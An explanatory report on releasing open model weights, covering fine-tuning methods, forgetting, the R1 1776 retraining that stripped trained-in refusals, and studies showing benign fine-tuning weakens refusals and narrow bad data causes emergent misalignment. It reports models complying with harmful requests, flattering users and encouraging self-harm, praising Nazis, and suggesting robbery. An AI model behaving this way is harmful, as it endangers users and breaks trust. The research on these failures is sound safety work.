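# Releasing pretrained model weights: what recipients can do without the training data, and what control remains

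## What does a recipient of model weights get, and what is held back?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers that training produces. The weights and the model's architecture, which is the fixed plan of calculations that uses them, together determine what the model does. Examples include Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot AI's Kimi and OpenAI's gpt-oss. A recipient, any third party with a copy, can run the model on its own computers, train it further and pass it on. Most developers who publish weights do not release the training data, which is the text and other material the model learned from.

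Releasing model weights is common practice. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) puts the number of text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish weights, at more than 200,000. Many of these are adaptations of another developer's model, made by people who never saw the original training data. What they can do without that data, and how much control the original developer keeps, depends first on what the released file contains.

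### How text becomes weights

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient example because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) describes it in unusual detail. Its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of 16,384 numbers. These lists pass through 126 layers, each of which multiplies them by large grids of weights and mixes in information from earlier tokens. The model then computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The lookup table has about 2 billion weights (128,000 × 16,384), and the layers hold nearly all the rest of the 405 billion.

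Nobody sets these numbers by hand. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, starts from random values and a huge body of text. The model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, and the training software scores the result with a quantity known as the loss:

L = −log p(next token | preceding tokens)

The loss is small when the model gave the right token a high probability. For every weight w, the software works out how L would change if w rose slightly, then moves w a small step in the direction that lowers L. In its simplest form the rule is

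w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In Meta's main run each step averaged over some 16 million tokens, so 15.6 trillion tokens took about a million steps. The weights keep only the accumulated effect of all those small moves. No entry in the file links a weight to a document, and the effect of any one document spreads across billions of numbers.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, as if filling out a quiz sheet. Post-training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. Meta's researchers alternated two methods over several rounds. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example instructions paired with good responses. Direct preference optimisation trains it on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. This stage also included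 training for tool use and safety. Post-training changes the numbers in the file but not its size. Meta released the 405B model both as a base model, with pretraining only, and as a post-trained "Instruct" version.

Post-training now matters more than it did then. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the second *International AI Safety Report* that capability gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. One example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in October 2026. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers from the model's size that Moonshot built it on the same base as its predecessor, a model of 2.8 trillion weights, and changed mainly the post-training, using far more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) across hundreds of kinds of task. The training data of a recent model therefore includes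 both the pretraining text and the tasks, example answers and ratings used afterwards, and a recipient usually gets neither.

### What the download contains

A typical release is a folder made up almost entirely of the weights, which the developer splits across many files. A short configuration file describes the architecture, including the number of layers, their width and their arrangement. The weights are useless without the tokenizer files, which are needed to convert text into the token numbers the model takes as input. A licence sets out the terms of use, and a model card, usually a few pages long, describes the intended uses, test results and known limits. Some developers also publish extras, such as Meta's Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens the main model's inputs and outputs, though recipients can choose not to run it.

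A release of model weights normally lacks the training data, the code that collected and cleaned it, and the logs of the training run. Meta's technical paper is more detailed than many and a good guide to how much a recipient can learn from a description. The training text ran to the end of 2023. Roughly half the tokens were general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code, and 8% text in languages other than English. The researchers removed known adult sites and websites that held a lot of personal information, and deleted any line that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. They used an earlier Llama model to help judge which pages to keep.

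A recipient still cannot find out whether a particular book, news site or patients' forum was in the training data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* says only that the data came from "a variety of data sources" and that much of it came from the web. Özcan and colleagues mention competitive advantage and privacy as reasons developers withhold such details, and copyright lawsuits are another. Özcan and colleagues also object to calling these releases "open", because nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without its data and training code.

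### A worked example of scale

Meta's figures allow a rough comparison between the size of the released weights and that of the withheld training data. The 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. The training data is 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta measured an average of 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English, and a plain English character takes one byte, so the data comes to about 61 terabytes of text, some 76 times the size of the weights. The 61 terabytes is an estimate, since code splits into tokens differently and many non-English characters need two or more bytes, but the total is safely in the tens of terabytes.

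The weights have room for 0.42 bits per token of training text, less than it takes to record one yes-or-no answer, so they cannot contain a full copy of the data, even compressed. Winning entries in the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia without losing any data, have shrunk it about ninefold. At that rate, Meta's text would still fill nearly 7 terabytes, more than eight times the size of the weights file.

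The ratio is an average, so it cannot rule out that the weights contain a particular text. A model need not spread its capacity evenly. It could store some passages word for word, especially ones that recur often in the training data, and keep almost nothing of the rest. A later section covers how much text can be recovered in practice. An 810-gigabyte file has room for 1.6 million uncompressed books of half a million characters each, but that figure overstates how much text the model can store. Engineers routinely round weights to 8 or even 4 bits with little loss of quality, and a large share of the weights must encode grammar, arithmetic and general facts that belong to no single document.

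Training the model also took far more computing resources than a recipient needs to download and run it. Training required 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the speed Meta reports, 400 trillion operations per second per chip, that is about 67 days without a pause. Downloading the weights over a one-gigabit connection takes under two hours. Running the model requires more hardware, because at 16 bits the weights alone fill the memory of eleven such chips, but a university department or a small company could afford that.

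### Degrees of release

Publishing the weights is one choice among several. The table runs from the most closed arrangement to the most open.

| Form of release | What outsiders can do | Who holds the weights | Who can see the original training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Send inputs and receive outputs through a website or programming interface | The original developer, and any cloud company that runs the model for it | The original developer |
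| Hosted fine-tuning | Also train a variant on their own examples, on the developer's machines | The original developer, including the variant | The original developer; customers see only the examples they supply |
| Gated download | Run, change and copy the model after approval or after accepting terms | The original developer, approved recipients, and anyone to whom they pass a copy | The original developer |
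| Open weights | The same, with no approval | Anyone | The original developer |
| Fully open | Also inspect the data and repeat the training | Anyone | Anyone, apart from material the developer may not legally share |

A developer hands over control of the weights once others can download them, even if they need approval first, but recipients can see the training data only in a fully open release. The approval requirement is a weak barrier. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and about a week later somebody posted a copy on a file-sharing network.

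People have long disagreed about what "open" means for AI models. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998, published a definition of open-source AI. It requires the weights, the code used to train and run the model, and what the OSI calls "data information", an account of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. Developers must list the data they used that is public or that others can buy or license, and say where to get it. For data they cannot share, they need only describe where it came from and how they selected, labelled and filtered it.

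Free-software advocates, including the Software Freedom Conservancy, objected that accepting a description of the training data in place of the data itself abandons the principle of open source. Programmers need source code to study and change a program, and in the advocates' view training data plays the same role for a model, so a description of the data no more counts as "source" than a description of the code would. The OSI answered that the law often lets developers train on material they may not redistribute, such as medical records, and that requiring the data itself would confine open-source AI to a niche.

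The OSI and its critics disagree about what someone needs in order to modify a model. The weights are usually enough to change how a model behaves on some task, as the spread of fine-tuning (further training on new, usually much smaller, data) shows, and this supports the OSI. But someone who wants to know whether a model learned from a faulty or malicious document, or to train it again without that document, needs the document, so the critics have the stronger case there. The leading developers do not meet even the OSI's weaker standard. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that the OSI asks for. Some models are fully open. Mozilla's example is from a Swiss public consortium, which trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code.

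### A download cannot be undone

A developer can quickly change or switch off a model it hosts, but not a copy that someone has downloaded. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases to show the difference. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do this for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Casper and colleagues do not suggest that gpt-oss-120b has a comparable fault, but they point out that if one were found, OpenAI could take down its own copy and publish a better model, while every existing copy would still work as before.

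The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, listed the powers a developer has when it hosts its own model in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The developer can watch for misuse and disrupt it, improve safeguards as people find holes in them, decide who gets access, and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up all of these powers. Recipients often want the model for that reason. AISI also lists two benefits for people who depend on an open-weight model: no supplier can change or retire it, and they can run it without sending their data to anyone.

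Because releasing weights is irreversible, some developers now delay it. The Chinese company Z.ai said in August 2026 that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### How far behind open-weight models are in late 2026

How much the lost control matters depends partly on how capable the models are, and open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each major open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached its score on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind by 3 December, because the lag grows daily until a better open-weight model appears.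 Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The distance to the frontier is greater than these figures, because they exclude the stronger models that large laboratories have not released.

For offensive hacking, AISI estimated the lag in July at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Both ends of the new range come from one model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On 70 short security tasks, it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. On a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Opus 4.5, then nearly seven months old. AISI put less trust in the second comparison because it had only a few such simulations. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also placed the model's cyber skills level with Opus 4.6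 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

In later tests, the capability of open-weight models has changed more than their lag behind closed models. The two institutes tested Kimi K3 together that same month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated the lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI's newest figures, from 8 December, are in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, even though Moonshot, according to Maier, had deliberately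 reduced Kimi's ability to write working exploits before releasing it. Claude Mythos 5 is a closed model from June, about five months before Kimi's weights came out. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

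## How can a model be adapted without its training data?

A recipient can continue training a model from the point where its developer stopped, because a training step needs only the current weights and a new example. Say the example pairs an input x with a desired output y. Fine-tuning software then updates the weights by the rule

θ_new = θ − η · ∇L(θ; x, y)

This is the pretraining rule written for all the weights at once. Here θ is the full list of current weights, the gradient ∇L lists ∂L/∂w for each of them, and L and η are again the loss and the learning rate. The only difference is that the recipient now supplies x and y. The rule does not use the old documents, and whatever influence they had is already in θ.

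For example, suppose a model with a single weight, w, predicts y = w·x. Its developer trained it on data in which y was always twice x, so w is 2. A recipient who has never seen that data has one new example, x = 1 and y = 3. With squared error as the loss, L is (2 − 3)² = 1 and the gradient is 2 × (2 − 3) × 1 = −2. At a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves w from 2 to 2.2 and reduces the loss to 0.64. More steps bring w close to 3. The recipient can do all of this without knowing how w came to be 2.

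Casper and colleagues point to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, which is why a few thousand examples can be enough to specialize a general model.

### The main methods

Recipients have several ways to change a model, and some of them involve no training at all.

| Method | What the recipient must supply | Computing needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Example inputs with good outputs, often thousands | Modest arithmetic, but memory for about four times the weights |
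| Low-rank adaptation | The same | Little more memory than running the model |
| Continued pretraining | Plain text, from millions to many billions of tokens | Grows with the amount of text |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks and a way to score answers | High, since the model writes many answers to each task |
| Merging | Two or more models with a common base | Simple arithmetic on the files |
| Quantisation | Nothing, or a small sample of text | Minutes to hours |
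| Distillation | Prompts, which a larger model answers | Running the larger model, then training the smaller |

Full fine-tuning applies the update rule to every weight. Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 405B work out at about six operations per weight per token, so training a 14-billion-weight model for one pass over 1,000 examples of 512 tokens each would take about 4.3 × 10¹⁶ operations. A single H100 chip running at the speed Meta reported would finish in under two minutes. Memory is a harder constraint than computing time. The usual training software stores three further numbers for each weight: its gradient and running averages of its past gradients and their squares. At 16 bits per number, a model that needs 28 gigabytes to run needs at least 112 to train, which is more than the 80 gigabytes on an H100.

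Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of that memory cost. It freezes each original grid of weights W and trains two thin grids, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

A weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights. A rank-16 adapter for it consists of a matrix B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and a matrix A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together, B and A have 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 weights, or 0.78% as many as W. Their product BA is the same size as W and can change every entry in it. But each column of BA is a mixture of the same 16 columns of B, so the adapter can change the layer's output in only 16 independent directions, which is enough for many tasks.

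The memory savings are large because the training software keeps its extra numbers only for the adapter. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) estimates this overhead at three times the size of the adapter, compared with three times the size of the model in full fine-tuning. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reports that it cut the number of trainable weights in OpenAI's GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three. The method saves less arithmetic, because the error signal must still travel back through the frozen layers to reach the early adapters. A recipient can pass on the adapter as a small separate file, or add BA to W once and publish an ordinary set of weights.

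Continued pretraining trains the model further on plain text with the original next-token loss, so it needs no example questions or answers. It suits a recipient with a large body of text in a specialist field or an under-served language. At six operations per weight per token, training an 8-billion-weight model on 10 billion tokens takes 4.8 × 10²⁰ operations. That is two weeks on one H100 or under two days on eight. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 80,000 times as many operations.

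Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a grader, such as a program that runs the model's code and checks the result. The model writes several answers to each task, and the software raises the probability of those that scored above the group's average and lowers the rest:

θ_new = θ + η · (r − r̄) · ∇log p(answer)

where r is the answer's score, r̄ the average score, and p(answer) the probability the model gave to that answer. If two of eight attempts succeed and success scores 1, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Nobody has to write a model answer, but the computer must generate eight attempts for every task, each perhaps thousands of tokens long. Post-training can achieve a great deal on its own. The gains of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came from post-training on an unchanged base, and outside companies build on others' weights too, as the coding-tool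 company Cursor did with Moonshot's Kimi.

Merging combines models that recipients have fine-tuned from the same base. For each one, the recipient subtracts the base weights to get a list of differences, then adds some or all of each list back to the base:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁(θ₁ − θ_base) + λ₂(θ₂ − θ_base)

The multipliers λ set how much of each model to include. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.56 in a version tuned for programming and 0.47 in one tuned for French. With both multipliers at 1, the merged value is 0.50 + 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.53. The two changes partly cancel, which is a weakness of the method because either skill may suffer. The sum isn't guaranteed to work, so people try several multipliers and test the results.

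Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the file size. An 8-bit number has 256 possible values. If the weights in a grid run from −0.1 to 0.1, those values lie about 0.0008 apart, and the software rounds each weight to the nearest one. Some methods run a little sample text through the model to find which weights must be rounded most carefully, and any ordinary text works for this.

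Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In the simplest form, the student is fine-tuned on the teacher's answers to a set of prompts. A recipient who holds the teacher's weights can also train the student to match the teacher's full list of next-token probabilities, which carries more information than the single token the teacher produced. DeepSeek used the simplest form to make smaller versions of its reasoning model, R1, by fine-tuning Meta's Llama models, among others, on text that R1 had written. DeepSeek owned R1, but it was a recipient of the Llama models and had no access to Meta's training data.

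### What the missing data costs

By the time w reaches 3, the single-weight model above fits the old data worse. On that data, where y was twice x, its loss at x = 1 has risen from 0 to 1. This happened because the loss used for the updates measured only the new example. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when a model trained only on new material gets worse at what it could do before.

The standard remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data so that the loss covers both:

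L_total = L_new + λ · L_replay

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes replay as the most widely adopted defence, and *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) notes that even a small share of old data helps. Recipients of an open-weight model usually have no old data to replay, but they can substitute similar public text or have the model generate some. They can also use the original weights as a reference and penalise the new model when its output probabilities drift from the original model's. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they become more different.

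In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) measured how much these substitutes help. They trained LoRA adapters for four of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, which have 1.5 to 14 billion weights. The five writing tasks used for training, such as simplifying a text or composing a headline, had 1,000 examples each. Before and after training, the researchers scored each model on six general tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction-following. For replay they used passages from a public web collection, since Alibaba has not released Qwen's training data. The table gives averages over all four models, in points.

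| Training recipe | Change in general score | Change in score on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| New examples only | −15.4 | +2.5 |
| With one web passage per example | −5.4 | +2.4 |
| With a KL penalty and no web text | −1.2 | +1.8 |
| With both | +0.1 | +1.5 |

The 15.4-point fall is a quarter of the models' general ability, even though the adapters were less than 0.5% the size of the model. The 14-billion-weight model lost the most, 20.9 points, and ended below the untouched 1.5-billion-weight version. Many practitioners expect LoRA to limit forgetting because it trains so few weights, and this result is strong evidence against relying on that. Some of the drop may reflect a change in how the models answer more than lost knowledge, since a model trained on headlines could start answering everything too briefly, but users would notice the damage either way.

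The third row matters most for a recipient because the KL penalty needs only the original weights, not the old data or a stand-in for it. The penalty removed over 90% of the loss, but it also reduced the gain on the new task. A penalty a tenth as strong, combined with three web passages per example, kept the whole gain, while the general score fell by 2 points.

Riemer and colleagues could not compare their web text with the original pretraining data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small model of 205 million weights themselves, so they could compare substitute text with the actual data. When they then trained the model on mathematics, text it had generated prevented forgetting as well as its pretraining data did. They also tested a released model, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, by teaching it Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Given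 only the marker that opens a document, the model generated passages resembling its pretraining text, including a medical abstract, a retelling of Cinderella and some Python code. Replaying such passages with a KL penalty almost eliminated the forgetting.

The two studies partly disagree. Riemer and colleagues also tried text written by the model, but found it too uniform to help. The results may differ because the teams produced the text differently. Marek and colleagues also found that training directly on substitute text, without the KL penalty, made forgetting worse than no replay at all. They attribute this to the model having to learn the unfamiliar text as well. In the Qwen experiment, however, training directly on substitute text cut the loss by two thirds. A recipient who relies on such text would therefore be wise to add the penalty and test the result.

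Even perfect replay is limited by the model's capacity. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits of information per weight. A small model trained on a vast amount of text comes close to filling that capacity, and can then learn new material only by overwriting old. In their experiments, larger models with spare capacity forgot less. Riemer and colleagues found that larger models forgot more. Nobody has yet reconciled the two results, which came from models that differed greatly in both size and training.

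Other methods don't use replay. According to work that Riemer and colleagues discuss, reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than fine-tuning on fixed answers, partly because the model trains on text it generated. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) proposes changing only the learning rate. Lower learning rates cause less forgetting, though Marek and colleagues found that they require many more steps to reach the same result.

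Access to the original data still has advantages. The developers of Jupiter-N, a model built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, could replay part of Nemotron's post-training data because Nvidia had published it (*Jupiter-N Technical Report*, 2026). They also added examples that Nemotron had generated, which let them choose the skills to protect. Old data may also help the model learn the new task. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* cites a 2026 study by Kotha and Liang in which replaying general text made learning from the new examples up to twice as efficient.

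### A worked case: R1 1776

In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity AI released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. DeepSeek had published R1's weights a month earlier under a licence that allows modification, but had not published the training data. R1 refused many questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or answered with the Chinese government's position. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains that DeepSeek's own app also had filters that interrupted or overwrote answers. People who ran the downloaded model avoided these filters, but not the refusals trained into the weights.

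Perplexity used ordinary fine-tuning. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, human experts listed about 300 censored topics, and the team built a classifier to spot questions on them in several languages. The team used it to select 40,000 prompts and dropped any that contained personal information. For each prompt, the team produced a factual answer with step-by-step reasoning in R1's usual style, then trained the model on the pairs. Computing was a bigger obstacle than data. R1 has 671 billion weights, so by the four-numbers-per-weight rule, full fine-tuning needs about 5.4 terabytes of memory, which requires at least 68 H100s.

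Perplexity tested the retrained model on more than 1,000 sensitive questions, using human and AI judges. The original R1 had censored about 85% of them, and the new model censored none. General ability hardly changed. The score on 30 competition mathematics problems fell from 80.96% to 79.8%, about a third of one problem, and scores on three other public tests changed by a few tenths of a point. Perplexity's *R1 1776* model card concludes that the retraining had "no impact on its core reasoning capabilities".

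Outside researchers confirmed the main claim. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censored and that three models from OpenAI and Meta did not treat as harmful. R1 1776 refused none of them. However, its answers were not always accurate. For 600 of the prompts, the researchers asked two OpenAI models whether R1 1776's answer or one they had managed to get from the unmodified R1 was more factual. One preferred the original R1's answer 62.5% of the time and the other 58%. In one case, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen and a co-author of the Charter 08 manifesto, but he was neither.

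The comparison suggests that R1 already contained much of the information it refused to give, and that the retraining reduced refusals more than it added information, though AI judges make mistakes and a 58% preference is modest. The retraining may also have introduced errors. Perplexity did not reveal where its 40,000 answers came from, as The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* noted, so outsiders cannot tell whether the errors were in the new training data. Anyone who builds on R1 1776 lacks both DeepSeek's training data and Perplexity's.

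The change was also fragile. Perplexity had made a smaller version with 70 billion weights, based on one of DeepSeek's distilled Llama models. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found that this version answered questions on all the politically sensitive topics they tried at 16 bits, but refused ten groups of topics, including Tiananmen, after quantisation to 8 bits. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's paid service had been running the 8-bit version, while the company had evaluated the 16-bit one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

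Rounding is a plausible explanation, though Rager and colleagues did not test it. Fine-tuning often changes each weight only slightly. If the possible 8-bit values lie 0.0008 apart and retraining shifted a weight by 0.0003, the old and new weights will usually round to the same value, and that change is lost. The practical lesson is to test the exact file that users will run.

### How many derived models exist

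Others soon adapted R1 1776 in turn. Its Hugging Face page lists 11 fine-tuned versions, 12 quantised ones, an adapter and a merge, and R1 1776 is itself one of 285 listed fine-tuned versions of DeepSeek-R1. Such family trees are common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which mapped 1.86 million models on the site, shows one for IBM's Granite 3.1 with 146 derivatives.

Alibaba's Qwen is now the most popular starting point. In an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models on its site derived from Qwen and 82,506 derived from Google's models. Qwen's total was 2.6 times Meta's, which puts Meta's at about 58,000. Developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, or about 40,000 in all, more than a quarter of Qwen's total. The Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT gives a figure of over 300,000 Qwen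 derivatives, which is not limited to Hugging Face.

Alibaba's Qwen models have overtaken Meta's as a base for new derivatives. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) found that Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11%. This is partly because Alibaba publishes many small models that people can adapt on modest hardware. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three quarters of downloads in the report's data.

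These counts depend on what people declare. Lambert and Brand identify a derivative by a tag on its page that names the parent model. They exclude models with five or fewer downloads and copies merely repackaged to run on a personal computer. Hugging Face's totals are not directly comparable with theirs, and neither method can count models that companies adapt and keep private. Some derivatives are adapted from other derivatives rather than directly from the original model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that 7% of downloads on Hugging Face go to models at least two rounds of adaptation away from the original.

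## Why can harmless adaptation change a model in unforeseen ways?

A recipient may fine-tune a model only to change how it handles tax forms, but the same weights are used for every answer, so an update that improves one behaviour can shift others, including some that no training example touches. One result is catastrophic forgetting. In the cases below, the model usually stays fluent and capable, but its conduct changes.

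A toy model with two weights, w and v, shows how this can happen. For each request, it computes an answering score w·i, where i is 1 for any instruction, and a refusing score v·h, where h is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. It then picks the response with the higher score. With w = 2 and v = 3, it answers harmless requests (2 against 0) and refuses harmful ones (2 against 3). A recipient now trains it on harmless instructions paired with direct answers. This raises w, say to 3.5, but leaves v unchanged, because h is 0 in every example and so the gradient for v is also 0. The model now answers harmful requests too (3.5 against 3), although the training data contained nothing harmful.

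### Ordinary training weakens refusals

Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, gave the first clear demonstration of this in real chat models. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat for one pass over Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the replies. The share with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Fine-tuning on Dolly, a second instruction set, weakened safety slightly less. The effect varied by type of request, with malware and fraud among the weaker areas.

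The broadest recent measurement comes from Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five harmless datasets, and tested each on 288 harmful requests. They counted 84 of the 138 as weakened, meaning that the version complied with at least 10 percentage points more of these requests than the original model did. The table covers the 120 versions made with LoRA, each trained on only 1,600 examples.

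| Model | Harmful requests the original complied with | Range across 15 LoRA versions | Versions with weakened refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 0.3–59.0% | 9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.1% | 1.4–33.7% | 9 |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 21.9–91.7% | 9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3% | 1.7–23.6% | 4 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1.0% | 0.3–47.6% | 10 |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.4% | 0.7–35.8% | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.1% | 0.3–21.9% | 9 |
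| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.7% | 0.3–21.9% | 9 |

The type of data mattered most. General instructions and programming instructions usually weakened refusals, while school mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly did not. The exception was OLMo 2, in which the mathematics problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points. Changing only the random seed also moved compliance by up to 26 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that the same mathematics problems substantially weakened safety in Llama 3.1 8B, where Cao and colleagues saw no such loss. A dataset that proved safe under one training recipe may therefore not be safe under another.

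To find out what had changed inside the models, Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using each original model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute while reading a request. They then applied the classifier unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, it worked as well as before in all 138, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, the gap between the two kinds of request had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the weakened versions, compared with 87% in the others. Information about harm was still present, as v is in the invented model, but it apparently had less influence on how the answer began. This is a correlation, and the researchers do not claim to have found the cause. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that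 fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that turns recognition of harm into a refusal. Other researchers blame a few unusual training examples or aggressive training settings.

Having the original training data would probably have helped only a little. The relevant part is the developer's safety examples. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested their effect by safety-training two versions of Llama 2 7B, one on 5,000 examples that resembled Alpaca and the other on 5,000 that did not. Both began with harmful response rates of about 7%. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the first reached 44.7% and the second 39.7%. A recipient who could compare the two datasets might therefore have avoided about 5 points of a rise of more than 30, but most of the rise would have happened anyway. Even the 5 points are uncertain, because in a repeat with 1,000 safety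 examples, a random selection did worse than both the similar and the dissimilar sets. OLMo 2 was still affected by the mathematics problems, even though its training data is public.

### Narrow bad data can have broad effects

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 Python programming tasks in which the answers contained security flaws and did not mention them. The model then sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) says the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had picked for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the better guide to how common the behaviour was.

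*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets that Betley's team used. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but users gave a legitimate reason for requesting it, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset caused broad misalignment in the original tests. The second control suggests that insecure code alone did not cause the misalignment, and that it mattered whether the answers implied bad intent.

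A well-meaning recipient may well have a dataset with many wrong answers. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Training on the incorrect answers caused broad misalignment, but training on the correct ones did not. One model trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. The researchers also mixed good and bad answers, and mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong or 75% of the code was insecure.

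Susceptibility varies between models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained twelve open-weight models on insecure code, twice each, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both among the largest, became misaligned both times. Training on reckless medical advice affected all twelve. This is less surprising, since the test included questions about harm and safety, which are close in subject to the medical training data.

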